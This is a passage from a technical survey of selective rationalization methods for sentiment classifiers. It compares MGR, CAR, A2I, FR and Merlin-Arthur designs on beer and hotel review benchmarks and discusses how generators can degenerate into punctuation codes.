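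Research on emergent communication offers a closer parallel to MGR's separate learning rates than to its number of generators. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, found that adding networks that all learn at the same speed did not improve the shared code, but that larger populations developed more stable and structured codes when learning speeds varied.

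### Codes that conflict

A better argument for several generators, which the MGR paper does not make, depends on whether the generators' signals agree rather than on how varied they are. In later work, Liu and colleagues prove that if one generator makes a meaningless pattern indicate a positive label, a sufficiently flexible second generator can make the same pattern indicate a negative one. When both train with the same predictor, their signals cancel out.

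Suppose that three generators all use the full stop and the comma as a code, and that each is equally likely to use either mark for "positive", independently of the others. All three agree with probability 2 · (1/2)³, or one quarter. With five generators the probability is 1/16, and with nine it is 1/256. When three generators disagree, two use the code one way and the third uses it the other way. Each mark then has its more common meaning only two thirds of the time, and the lowest cross-entropy a predictor can reach is 0.64, compared with 0.69 for guessing and zero for an agreed code.

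The effect is stronger at the start of training, when codes are only slight imbalances. In the earlier example, a generator selected the full stop in 30 of 50 positive reviews and 20 of 50 negative ones, and learning this pattern lowered the cross-entropy by 0.02. If a second generator has the same imbalance and a third has the opposite one, together they select the full stop in 80 positive and 70 negative reviews. The full stop then indicates a positive label with probability 0.53, and learning the pattern lowers the cross-entropy by only about 0.002, roughly a ninth as much as with one generator. Averaged over all combinations, including those in which the three generators agree, the reduction is about a third of that with one generator.

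Words that express an opinion do not cancel out in this way. Suppose that "stale" occurs in 40 of 100 negative reviews and 5 of 100 positive ones. If a generator selects the word wherever it occurs, 89% of the selections come from negative reviews, and the share is the same with three such generators. To reverse the word's meaning, a generator would have to skip it in nearly all the negative reviews that contain it, whereas it can reverse the meaning of a full stop just by selecting it in the other class. Using several generators therefore reduces the early reward for a code but leaves the reward for real evidence unchanged.

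*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with the same structure. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers look alike and give 1 point, and the tenth gives 0.9. Strangers who pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Both do better with the 0.9 lever, which they can find without agreeing beforehand. Punctuation codes are like the nine identical levers, and opinion words like the tenth.

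The comparison also shows a limit of the argument. The lever problem arises because the players have never trained together, but MGR's generators do train together, through their common predictor. Two networks that train together can settle on any of the nine levers and earn the full point. If two generators use the same code and the third reverses it, the third has a cross-entropy of 1.10, which is worse than guessing. It can lower this by selecting opinion words, but also by switching to the other two's code, which then works perfectly. To prevent such agreements, Hu and colleagues randomly relabel the interchangeable options throughout training. MGR randomises its generators only once, through their initial weights, so conflict between generators can delay a shared code but cannot rule one out, and generators that use different marks do not conflict at all.

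Conflict between generators does not stop the model from relying on spurious correlations. Praise for a beer's appearance is positive no matter which generator selects it, so three generators that all choose the wrong aspect reinforce one another. Only the majority argument for MGR addresses this failure, and most of the generators may start out choosing the wrong aspect.

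## What did the experiments with several generators find?

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested MGR on the original and decorrelated beer reviews and on the hotel reviews. They used small recurrent networks (GRUs) and, in all but one experiment, three generators. MGR's rationales matched the human annotations better than those of any earlier method they compared. But they took most of the scores for those methods from other papers, and RNP has since scored much better on the same data.

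### The original beer reviews

Two of the rival methods address the correlation between aspect ratings in the original reviews. INVRAT splits the training data into groups and penalises rationales whose relation to the label changes from group to group. Inter-RAT uses backdoor adjustment, a causal inference technique meant to remove the influence of a common cause, such as a brewery's reputation that raises all the ratings of its beers.

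Liu and colleagues set the target length so that each model selected about 10%, 20% or 30% of the tokens. The table gives rationale F1.

| Sparsity and aspect | RNP | INVRAT | Inter-RAT | MGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, appearance | 23.6 | 36.2 | 54.6 | 65.0 |
| 10%, aroma | 37.6 | 40.1 | 51.1 | 62.8 |
| 10%, palate | 24.0 | 39.5 | 40.2 | 61.1 |
| 20%, appearance | 42.0 | 62.8 | 68.6 | 79.8 |
| 20%, aroma | 43.5 | 37.5 | 52.8 | 71.9 |
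| 20%, palate | 27.8 | 33.5 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| 30%, appearance | 30.5 | 53.4 | 60.8 | 71.1 |
| 30%, aroma | 36.4 | 33.8 | 49.6 | 60.1 |
| 30%, palate | 22.6 | 32.3 | 32.8 | 38.7 |

MGR's largest lead over Inter-RAT is 20.9 points, on palate at both 10% and 20%. Its lead is 5.9 points on palate at 30% and more than 10 points in every other case.

MGR's palate F1 fell from 61.1 at the shortest selection length to 38.7 at the longest, but the highest possible F1 also fell. Annotators marked only 12.4% of the text for palate, so a model that selects 30% must include a lot of unmarked text. If a model selects a share S of the tokens and annotators marked a share A, the highest possible F1 is 2·min(S, A)/(S + A). For palate, this maximum is about 93 at the shortest length and 58 at the longest, and MGR reached roughly two thirds of it in both cases.

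### A stronger score for RNP

Liu and colleagues copied every score in that table except MGR's from the paper that introduced Inter-RAT. A year later, *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gave new RNP results for the same correlated reviews. It shares several authors with the MGR paper, and both used GRUs. Both papers also average their results for these reviews over five random seeds, which set the initial weights and other random choices in training, so the results can be compared directly. The numbers after ± are standard deviations.

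| Sparsity and aspect | RNP, 2024 | MGR | MGR's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, appearance | 60.0 ± 1.2 | 63.8 ± 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 10%, aroma | 43.5 ± 21.7 | 61.9 ± 1.1 | 18.4 |
| 10%, palate | 52.4 ± 1.2 | 57.9 ± 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 20%, appearance | 73.5 ± 1.8 | 82.1 ± 1.5 | 8.6 |
| 20%, aroma | 67.7 ± 2.4 | 72.7 ± 0.6 | 5.0 |
| 20%, palate | 47.0 ± 2.1 | 56.6 ± 1.8 | 9.6 |
| 30%, appearance | 70.3 ± 1.9 | 70.8 ± 0.3 | 0.5 |
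| 30%, aroma | 53.9 ± 5.4 | 61.0 ± 1.1 | 7.1 |
| 30%, palate | 34.0 ± 7.0 | 37.3 ± 1.4 | 3.3 |

MGR leads RNP by an average of 31 points with the copied scores and about 7 points with the 2024 scores. RNP's 2024 scores also beat Inter-RAT's published scores in eight of the nine settings. Plain RNP could therefore have produced most of MGR's large lead over Inter-RAT, so that lead is weak evidence for the value of extra generators.

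Both sets of RNP results use the same method and data, so the difference presumably comes from implementation and tuning. The 2024 paper uses RNP as a baseline for a different method, so its authors had no reason to make RNP look better than it is. But they may have learned to tune these networks better in the intervening year, in which case the same tuning might have improved MGR's results too. The average lead of 7 points is therefore a rough estimate.

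RNP's scores also varied more across seeds than MGR's, with a larger standard deviation in eight of the nine settings. For aroma at 10%, RNP's standard deviation is 21.7, almost exactly what four runs scoring about 54 and a fifth scoring zero would produce. If that is what happened, one RNP run failed completely, and MGR's lead over the other four was about 7.5 points, compared with 18.4 over all five. MGR's standard deviation is never above 2.3, so none of its 45 runs can have failed this badly. One such failure in 45 RNP runs could be bad luck, but RNP's wider spread in most settings suggests that three generators make training more reliable.

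In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues report scores from single runs. Six of the nine scores are above the corresponding five-seed average and three are below, which doesn't suggest that they picked the best runs. The largest difference is for palate at 10%, where the main run scored 61.1 and the average was 57.9.

### The decorrelated beer reviews and the hotel reviews

On the decorrelated beer reviews, Liu and colleagues set the target length close to the share of text that annotators marked. They compared MGR with A2R and with DMR, which trains the predictor to produce similar outputs and internal features for the rationale and the full text. On the hotel reviews, they also included CAR, the class-wise method of Chang and colleagues.

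Reported RNP scores on these benchmarks differ between papers. The table compares MGR with the best rival method in the MGR paper, and with the lowest and highest RNP scores from four papers: the MGR paper, Liu and colleagues' paper on FR, the 2024 paper, and Zhao and colleagues' paper.

| Aspect | MGR | Best rival in the MGR paper | RNP, lowest and highest | MGR's lead over the highest RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
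| Beer: appearance | 83.7 | 72.9 (A2R) | 72.3–73.2 | 10.5 |
| Beer: aroma | 76.5 | 70.0 (A2R) | 58.1–65.9 | 10.6 |
| Beer: palate | 66.6 | 58.0 (A2R) | 51.0–65.5 | 1.1 |
| Hotel: location | 56.2 | 53.1 (DMR) | 47.1–51.4 | 4.8 |
| Hotel: service | 45.7 | 43.3 (DMR) | 33.5–43.1 | 2.6 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 40.7 | 33.9 (CAR) | 31.6–35.6 | 5.1 |

The Palate result is the most uncertain because the reported scores for RNP differ. The MGR paper gives RNP 51.0, which puts MGR 15.6 points ahead. Zhao and colleagues list 61.5, which reduces the lead to 5.1 points, and the FR paper lists 65.5, which reduces it to 1.1. The FR paper appeared a year before the MGR paper and has the same first author, so its figure was available when the MGR paper came out.

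The 51.0 comes from the paper that introduced A2R, where both RNP and A2R selected one whole sentence per review, whereas MGR selects individual tokens. Selecting whole sentences can help because annotators also marked whole sentences, but a model limited to one sentence misses part of the evidence when they marked two. The version of A2R that Liu and colleagues built to select tokens scored well below MGR.

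The papers also seem to have calculated F1 differently. MGR's F1 is the harmonic mean of its average precision and recall, but the F1 scores copied for A2R are lower than A2R's precision and recall would give. For appearance, A2R's precision is 84.7 and its recall is 71.2, which gives an F1 of 77.4 instead of the listed 72.9. The A2R paper may have calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the results. With MGR's method, A2R's F1 scores would be 77.4, 75.1 and 62.5, and MGR's lead over A2R would shrink from 10.8, 6.5 and 8.6 points to 6.3, 1.4 and 4.1. The copied RNP scores for appearance and aroma would rise to 77.0 and 70.6, which would also cut MGR's lead over the highest RNP scores on those aspects to about 6 or 7 points.

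Liu and colleagues stopped MGR's training according to its accuracy on a validation set, without looking at the human rationales. They gave an advantage to the versions of DMR and A2R that they ran themselves by measuring F1 on the test set after every epoch and keeping the best result, to compensate for settings that might not have been ideal. The comparison with token-level A2R is therefore more reliable than the comparisons with copied scores, and MGR scores 9 to 13 points higher than token-level A2R on all three beer aspects.

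The hotel results are less certain than the beer results because Liu and colleagues give no spread across seeds and each aspect has only 200 annotated reviews. The 2.6-point lead on service could easily be noise. But the hotel evaluation is better in one respect. Its annotated reviews, unlike the beer reviews, are balanced between positive and negative, so poor rationales in negative reviews would lower the scores.

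### Recovering from a bad start

Liu and colleagues also repeated the skewed pre-training test on palate, first training the predictor on opening sentences, which are usually about appearance. MGR reached F1 scores of 64.0, 60.4 and 64.4 after 10, 15 and 20 epochs of this pre-training, slightly below the 66.6 it achieved with normal training. A2R's score had fallen to 0.6 after 20 epochs, and RNP's never exceeded 5.5.

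MGR did better after 20 epochs than after 15, although its starting point should have been worse. Scores from single runs like these can evidently vary by about four points for other reasons, but that is small compared with the gap between MGR and both RNP and A2R.

The gap may not come only from the extra generators, because RNP and A2R selected whole sentences in this test, while MGR selected tokens. A model that selects tokens can keep part of the opening sentence and add a few words about palate, which gives the predictor something new to learn from, whereas a model that must choose one sentence can only keep the opening sentence whole or drop it. FR, which also selects tokens but has one generator, scored 57.7, 54.5 and 52.9. MGR scored 6 to 12 points higher than FR, but most of the recovery is evidently possible without extra generators.

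The recovery is also hard to explain with the majority argument, because the predictor already fits the wrong text when the generators start. However, the severity of the test depends on how much the predictor learned beforehand, and so on its learning rate during pre-training, which Liu and colleagues don't give. If they used MGR's reduced rate for the predictor, 20 epochs would have left it less skewed than the predictors in the original test.

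In the body of the paper, Liu and colleagues present the test as evidence that MGR does not suffer from degeneration. In the appendix, they remark that it is "more like spurious correlation" and suggest that this may be why A2R fails it. The appendix description is more accurate, because when RNP was fully trapped, it selected the first sentence of every test review. Since that choice never varied, it could not signal the label, and the predictor had to rely on what those sentences said about the beer's appearance.

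A direct test of degeneration would start with a generator that already uses a code to pass on the label. In the FR paper's version of this test, the generator is pre-trained to signal the label through the first word, and FR's F1 stayed at 51.0 or above. The MGR paper does not include this test.

### Which parts of the method matter

To measure how much using different learning rates contributed, Liu and colleagues gave all three generators the same rate. On the decorrelated beer reviews, F1 fell from 83.7 to 81.5 for appearance, from 76.5 to 74.9 for aroma, and from 66.6 to 57.2 for palate.

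For palate, three generators with equal learning rates scored below both token-level RNP results (61.5 and 65.5), which used a single generator. For appearance and aroma, they still scored well above RNP, so different learning rates cannot be the main reason for MGR's advantage on those aspects.

The slower predictor might be responsible for the improvement. Slowing the predictor also helped a single generator in the FR paper. The MGR paper doesn't test one generator with MGR's slow predictor, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement comes from having three generators. The paper also doesn't specify whether the predictor kept its lower learning rate when the generators' learning rates were equal.

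Liu and colleagues also tried larger numbers of generators, but only for appearance in the original reviews, with about 20% of the text selected:

| Generators | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.8 | 85.6 |
| 5 | 85.3 | 86.3 |
| 7 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
| 9 | 85.6 | 86.0 |

Going from three generators to five raises F1 by 5.5 points in this comparison, but the run with three generators was a poor one. Measured against the five-seed average of 82.1 for three generators, the gain is 3.2 points, about twice the standard deviation. Adding more than five generators hardly changes F1.

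The majority argument does not explain this gain. Three generators already gave good results with all five seeds, so there were no failed runs left to prevent. The gain must have come from better selections within successful runs. The predictor's learning rate also falls as the number of generators grows, so this experiment again changes two things at once.

Keeping only the first generator after training hardly changes F1, but sharing one encoder among the generators can lower it sharply. Besides the collapse on appearance at 10% sparsity, F1 on aroma fell from 62.8 to 52.0 at 10% and from 60.1 to 50.0 at 30%. Liu and colleagues note that the shared version still beats Inter-RAT in most cases. However, it beats the 2024 RNP scores in only five of the nine settings and falls below them in all three at 30%. The full version of MGR beats RNP in all nine, so its advantage seems to depend on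 generators that can develop separately.

### Fewer codes or fewer wrong aspects?

Comparing MGR's gains on the original and decorrelated beer reviews is a simple way to separate its effect on spurious correlation from its effect on degeneration. Liu and colleagues found smaller gains on the decorrelated reviews, which they attributed to the missing spurious correlations. If so, a good part of MGR's benefit on the original reviews comes from avoiding text about the wrong aspect.

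The newer RNP scores weaken this conclusion. On the original reviews at 20% sparsity, MGR leads RNP by 8.6 points for appearance, 5.0 for aroma and 9.6 for palate. On the decorrelated reviews, its lead is 11.4, 18.4 and 1.1 points with the token-level RNP scores from the FR paper, and 10.5, 11.6 and 5.1 with Zhao and colleagues' scores. With either set of scores, only palate shows a larger gain on the original reviews, where the aspects are correlated.

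For appearance, correlation between the aspects does not seem to have hurt RNP. RNP scored 73.5 on the original reviews and 72.3 or 73.2 on the decorrelated ones, while selecting similar amounts of text. MGR's 8.6-point lead on the original reviews is therefore unlikely to come mainly from relying on fewer spurious correlations. The comparison is not exact, because the original training set is several times larger, which could have offset some of the harm from correlation.

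The gains on decorrelated appearance and aroma are the best evidence that MGR reduces degeneration, and the gain on correlated palate is the best evidence that it reduces spurious correlation. This evidence is indirect. F1 falls both when a generator selects a comma (degeneration) and when it selects a sentence about taste (spurious correlation), and Liu and colleagues did not count how often each happened. They also did not measure how well the unselected words predict the label, or test the rationales on a classifier trained without the generators. The hotel gains don't show which problem was reduced either, because there is no decorrelated version of those reviews for comparison.

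### Later reports of MGR's scores

No other group appears to have published a rerun of MGR on the beer or hotel reviews. *You Only Forward Once* (2023), which introduces a method based on a pretrained language model, includes MGR's scores on all three benchmarks but marks them as copied. It reports a higher F1 for its own method in every setting except palate at 20% sparsity, where MGR leads by 57.3 to 56.0. The comparison is between a large pretrained model and small recurrent networks, so it shows little about the effect of the number of generators.

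The same paper also repeats the low RNP scores for the original beer reviews, as do Zhao and colleagues in 2025. Both list 42.0 for RNP on appearance at 20% sparsity, although the 2024 runs averaged 73.5. Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2025 one includes MGR in its comparisons.

Ruggeri and Signorelli's version of MGR is the closest to an independent test, but they ran it on short social media posts, apparently without separate learning rates, so their results cannot confirm or refute the scores on reviews. Liu and colleagues have published their code, so others could run MGR and a well-tuned RNP side by side.

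## What happens when a second generator works against the first?

MGR's generators all minimize the same loss, so their objective doesn't prevent them from using the same code. Two other designs add a generator with an opposing goal. In CAR (class-wise adversarial rationalization; Chang et al., 2019), one generator imitates another's rationales using texts with a different label. In A2I (attack to inspection and instruction; Liu et al., 2025), the opposing generator selects words that make the predictor give the wrong label. Both designs rely on the fact that a token used as a code, such as a comma that signals "positive", also occurs in negative reviews, where the opposing generator can select it.

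### CAR: evidence and look-alikes

RNP produces one rationale per text, while CAR produces one for each class. A review gets both a rationale for "positive" and a rationale for "negative", whatever its label. Each class has three players. For the positive class they are:

- a factual generator, g_f, which selects text from positive reviews
- a counterfactual generator, g_c, which selects text from negative reviews that could pass for evidence from a positive one
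- a discriminator, d, which reads a rationale and estimates the probability that it came from the factual generator

The objectives for a class t are:

- Discriminator: minimise −P(Y=t)·E[log d(g_f(X)) | Y=t] − P(Y≠t)·E[log(1 − d(g_c(X))) | Y≠t]
- Factual generator: maximise E[d(g_f(X)) | Y=t]
- Counterfactual generator: maximise E[d(g_c(X)) | Y≠t]

Both generators also have the usual limits on how long and how scattered their selections can be. Both gain from a high score, but only the factual generator's rationale should receive one.

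Chang and colleagues give the example of a beer review with a positive appearance rating. In the positive-class game, the factual generator receives the review and selects "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention". The discriminator learns to give such text a high score. In the negative-class game, the counterfactual generator receives the same review and has to select words that could have come from a negative one. It selects "really light body like water". The discriminator should give this text a low score, but negative reviews contain similar complaints, so it cannot always distinguish the text from theirs.

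The second phrase describes how the beer feels in the mouth, not how it looks. It has the right sentiment for its purpose but belongs to the wrong aspect.

### Why a comma does not pay

Suppose the two classes are equally common and the positive-class factual generator selects a comma from every positive review. If every negative review also contains a comma, the counterfactual generator can select one each time. The discriminator then receives commas equally often from both generators and can do no better than a score of 0.5.

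The word "stale" from the earlier example occurs in 40 of 100 negative reviews and 5 of 100 positive ones. In the negative-class game, the factual generator can select it 40 times, but the counterfactual generator can copy it only 5 times. The best discriminator gives "stale" a score of 40/45, or 0.89. If both generators select nothing in the remaining reviews, an empty rationale scores 60/155, or 0.39. The factual generator's average score is 0.4 · 0.89 + 0.6 · 0.39 = 0.59, which is higher than the 0.5 for the comma.

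Chang and colleagues prove more generally that the counterfactual generator's best strategy is to select each word as often as the factual generator does, up to the word's frequency in the counterfactual generator's texts. The factual generator therefore gains only from words that are more frequent in its class than in the other. They conclude that CAR does not degenerate.

The proof assumes that the words in a review occur independently given its class, that the generators select each word independently, and that all players respond optimally. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) object in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* that features in real data are correlated and that a word's importance depends on the words around it. They also point out that the theorem gives no measure of rationale quality when the players are imperfect. In practice, a generator can benefit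 from using commas to signal the class for as long as the counterfactual generator fails to copy the code.

Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem does not rule out rationales based on spurious correlation. If praise for the taste is more common in reviews with a positive appearance rating, it counts as good evidence for that rating.

For two classes, the implementation needs only three networks: one generator per class and a shared discriminator. During training, each generator receives the true label and uses it to switch between factual and counterfactual selection. The label is unknown for a new review, so Chang and colleagues run both generators in factual mode. For a negative review, this gives the positive-class generator a combination of text and label that it never saw in training. They justify this by arguing that both modes should learn to select the same kind of words.

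### What CAR achieved

With about 10% of each review selected, CAR had a higher rationale F1 than RNP on five of six aspects:

| Aspect | RNP: F1 | CAR: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| Beer: aroma | 57.3 | 40.1 |
| Beer: palate | 47.5 | 50.9 |
| Hotel: location | 48.6 | 51.7 |
| Hotel: service | 39.1 | 41.1 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 33.0 | 33.9 |

The last CAR score comes from the MGR paper. *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) builds DMR on top of CAR and lists CAR's score as 31.2 instead, which would put it below RNP. The MGR paper's higher figure fits Chang and colleagues' statement that CAR came first on five aspects.

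The gains are small, between 0.9 and 3.7 points, and the comparison gives CAR a slight advantage because the evaluation scores whichever of its two rationales supports the review's true label, while RNP has only one rationale to score.

CAR lost 17 points on aroma. Chang and colleagues suggest that the annotated passages often mix praise and criticism, while CAR selects only one of the two and may fill the rest of its quota with text about other aspects.

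A test with human readers points to the same problem. Participants saw only the rationales of 100 reviews per aspect and guessed both the sentiment and the aspect. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for beer:

| Aspect | Sentiment: RNP | Sentiment: CAR | Aspect: RNP | Aspect: CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 72 | 85 | 72 | 72 |
| Aroma | 72 | 81 | 70 | 48 |
| Palate | 61 | 85 | 80 | 75 |

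CAR's rationales always made the sentiment clearer but never the aspect. The theory would predict this, since the game rewards any text typical of a class.

CAR did much better on Amazon reviews, which have a single overall rating. Chang and colleagues used reviews with separate lists of pros and cons as the reference, and F1 rose from 29.5 to 43.6 for books and from 31.3 to 46.4 for electronics. Part of this gain may come from the task, which suits a method that looks for pros and cons separately. None of these experiments measured how often either method used a code.

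### A2I: attacking the predictor

A2I keeps RNP's generator and predictor and adds an attacker, f_A, which is another generator. Training alternates between two steps. For two classes, they are:

- Generator and predictor: min over θ_G, θ_P of H(Y, f_P(f_G(X))) + min over θ_P of H([0.5, 0.5], f_P(f_A(X)))
- Attacker: min over θ_A of H(1 − Y, f_P(f_A(X)))

The second generator, called the attacker, learns to select text that makes the current predictor give the wrong label. The predictor then learns to give both labels equal probability on that text, while still learning the true label from the ordinary rationale. With n classes, the attacker is trained toward a randomly chosen wrong class, and the predictor's target is 1/n for each class. The attacker has a length penalty. It has no penalty for scattered selections because Liu and colleagues expect meaningless patterns to be scattered.

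Take the earlier example of 50 positive and 50 negative reviews that all contain a comma and a full stop. The generator selects the full stop in 45 positive reviews and 5 negative ones, so the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 when it receives a full stop. One round then goes as follows:

1. In each of the 50 negative reviews, the attacker needs the answer "positive", so it selects the full stop. In the positive reviews it selects the comma.
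2. The predictor now receives 100 full stops. For the generator's 50, the targets are 45 positive and 5 negative. For the attacker's 50, the target is half and half.
3. The predictor's best answer for a full stop is (45 + 25)/100 = 0.70.
4. The generator's cross-entropy from the code rises from 0.33 to 0.44, which makes other words more attractive.

The same calculation for a weaker and a stronger code gives:

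| Reviews in which the generator selects the full stop | "Positive" without attacker | "Positive" with attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 30 positive, 20 negative | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 45 positive, 5 negative | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 50 positive, 0 negative | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Even with the attacker, a perfect code still leads to the right label every time. But its cross-entropy rises from zero to 0.29, so real evidence can achieve a lower cross-entropy than the code.

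### When the predictor already uses real evidence

The attacker could also do harm by selecting a real complaint from a positive review, which would teach the predictor to treat a legitimate sign of a negative review as neutral.

Liu and colleagues show that the damage is limited. Suppose that a piece of evidence occurs in a share P₁ of the texts in its own class and P₂ of the texts in the other. If the generator and the attacker select it wherever they can, the predictor's confidence in the right class settles at

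1 − P₂/(2P₁ + 2P₂)

This probability is at least 0.75 if the evidence is at least as common in its own class as in the other. For "stale", with P₁ = 0.40 and P₂ = 0.05, it is 0.94, and the cross-entropy is 0.06. The generator therefore does better to select "stale" than a punctuation mark when a review contains the word, but the mark may still be the best choice in a review with no such word.

The formula also applies to a full stop that occurs in every review, where P₁ = P₂ = 1 and the confidence is exactly 0.75. The guarantee that real evidence survives therefore also means that a perfect code survives in weakened form. Real evidence and codes differ in how often the attacker can find the same pattern in the other class.

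Liu and colleagues argue that the attacker can also help with reviews that cover several aspects. If a reviewer likes a beer's appearance but not its taste, the attacker selects the complaint about taste, and the predictor learns to ignore it. But this depends on the ratings for the two aspects disagreeing. If praise for the taste occurs in 80% of reviews with a positive appearance rating and 20% of those with a negative one, the predictor still treats it as a sign of a good appearance, with a confidence of 0.90.

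### What A2I achieved

Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it makes the predictor give the opposite label. They first trained an attacker alongside plain RNP, without teaching the predictor to resist. On the three beer aspects, they call the attacker's success rate "remarkably high". With the full A2I method, the rate fell to around 50%.

The second result is good evidence against punctuation codes. If the predictor still gave a full stop a 0.75 probability of being "positive", the attacker could succeed almost every time by selecting one. However, an attacker trained from scratch against the finished predictor would be a harder test. The high success rate against RNP is more ambiguous because some attacks may have used real complaints, such as the watery body in CAR's example, or fragments that the predictor had never learned to classify.

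The next table shows rationale F1 with and without A2I. The beer data are the decorrelated reviews, and FR is the single-generator method with a shared encoder. In the last two datasets, the input is a graph and the rationale is a subset of its nodes.

| Dataset and sparsity | RNP | RNP + A2I | FR | FR + A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10% | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Appearance, 20% | 72.1 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
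| Appearance, 30% | 65.7 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| Aroma, 10% | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Aroma, 20% | 49.8 | 54.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Aroma, 30% | 52.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Palate, 10% | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Palate, 20% | 58.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 53.7 |
| Palate, 30% | 41.5 | 43.7 | 40.1 | 44.2 |
| Hotel location, 10% | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service, 10% | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
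| Hotel cleanliness, 10% | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
| BA2Motifs (graphs) | 36.4 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 42.3 |
| GOODMotif (graphs) | 43.2 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.1 |

A2I raised F1 in every comparison. On beer reviews, the average gain was 4.4 points over RNP and 3.0 over FR. All the text results come from one random seed, so any one gain is weak evidence. The gains across all 24 text comparisons are stronger evidence, but these comparisons share data and a seed, so they are not independent.

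The 13.6-point gain on hotel service is probably overstated, because Liu and colleagues copied the low RNP hotel scores from the FR paper. A2I's gains on the three hotel aspects are 0.3, 4.0 and 0.8 points against the best published RNP scores. The graph results are averages over five seeds, but each gain is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation.

### Letting the predictor decline to answer

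Wäldchen and colleagues' Merlin-Arthur classifier also has a cooperative and an adversarial generator, but it allows the predictor to answer "don't know". In their example, pictures of boats and islands all contain both sea and sky. The cooperative generator could use the sea to signal "boat" and the sky to signal "island". The adversarial generator can then select the sky from a picture of a boat. Since the predictor has no information about which generator made a selection, its best response is to answer "don't know" for both sea and sky, so the cooperative generator can no longer use them to signal the class.

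This design comes with a numerical guarantee for two classes. Let ε_c be the error rate on the cooperative generator's selections, and ε_s the rate at which the adversary gets a wrong label, each for the worse class. The precision of the selected features is the probability that another input with the same feature belongs to the same class. It is at least

1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B)

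B measures class imbalance, and α compares the adversary's success with the cooperative generator's. κ measures whether a group of features is concentrated in a few inputs of one class but spread over many in the other. If both error rates are 5% and B, α and κ are all 1, precision is at least 90%. If κ is 6 instead, the guaranteed minimum drops to 71%. No current method can confirm that κ is small for a real dataset, so the guarantee depends on assuming that it is.

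In Wäldchen and colleagues' experiment with census records, an adversary stopped the generator from using a code. The classifier had to accept only men, using one feature per person, while a penalty discouraged the generator from selecting "sex". Without an adversary, the generator signalled the answer by selecting education for men and working hours for women. With an adversary, it selected "sex" despite the penalty. Under a larger penalty, it could no longer signal the answer, and accuracy fell to 45%. Marital status and relationship had been removed from the data. When these features were available, the generator could use them to convey a person's sex because they were actually correlated with it.

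*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) applies the same game to recognisable concepts in images instead of pixels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the pixel version was 15.3% accurate and the concept version 83.3%. Yet the pixel version avoided a wrong label under attack 96.3% of the time. Resistance to attack therefore means little without accuracy, since a predictor that always declines to answer can never be misled.

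They also tested shortcuts with artificial scenes in which, for example, grey cubes appeared in only one class during training. On the simpler of two datasets, the concept version's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 94.2% when the shortcut disappeared. An ordinary nonlinear classifier using the same concepts fell less, from 98.7% to 95.0%. With 105 training examples that broke the shortcut, the concept version fell only to 97.1%, while the ordinary classifier fell to 94.8%. An adversary apparently needs some counterexamples to expose a correlation in the data. Turan and colleagues also report that training three networks against one another takes more computation and is less stable than training a linear classifier.

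### Opponents or allies?

The designs differ in what the extra generators do and in which networks remain after training:

| Method | Role of the added generator | Networks in training | Networks in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGR, three generators | Finds other evidence for the true label | 4 | 2 |
| CAR, two classes | Imitates evidence in texts of the other class | 3 | 3 |
| A2I | Finds text that gives the wrong label | 3 | 2 |
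| Merlin-Arthur | Finds text that gives the wrong label | 3 | 2 |

CAR needs both its generators after training because each one explains a different class. The other methods can discard their extra generators.

The adversarial designs are better suited than MGR to dealing with codes. MGR's generators give a punctuation mark opposite meanings only by chance, whereas an attacker is trained to find the opposite use in every round, and its objective doesn't reward agreement.

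MGR is better suited to a predictor that has never seen the right evidence, because another generator may supply it. An attacker selects text to mislead the predictor, which only learns to make less confident predictions from that text. Neither CAR's nor A2I's experiments include the skewed pre-training test, which would show whether an attacker can also help a generator and predictor escape interlocking.

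The hotel reviews allow a rough comparison of scores from different papers:

| Method | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAR | 51.7 | 41.1 | 33.9 |
| MGR | 56.2 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| RNP + A2I | 51.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
| FR + A2I | 57.3 | 47.7 | 39.4 |

MGR scores within two points of FR with A2I on every aspect, which is too close to rank them with 200 annotated reviews per aspect. FR alone scores almost as high as FR with A2I on location and cleanliness, so FR's shared encoder accounts for most of the score on those two aspects. A2I can be added to any model that has a predictor to attack, including MGR, but Liu and colleagues tested it only with RNP and FR.

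## Can a single generator be repaired without adding others?

FR's scores on the hotel reviews show that a model with one generator can come close to MGR. Several other methods keep a single generator and change something else, such as the learning rates, the words that reach the predictor, or the training objective. Some of them match MGR on the decorrelated beer reviews. One of these, DR, works by slowing the predictor down, which MGR does too.

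### FR: one encoder for both networks

In RNP, the generator and the predictor each have their own encoder. In FR (folded rationalization), they share one. The encoder first processes the full review, and a linear layer turns each token's vector into a probability of selection. Then, as in RNP, the predictor receives only the selected words (the rationale). The shared encoder processes them, and a second linear layer predicts the label.

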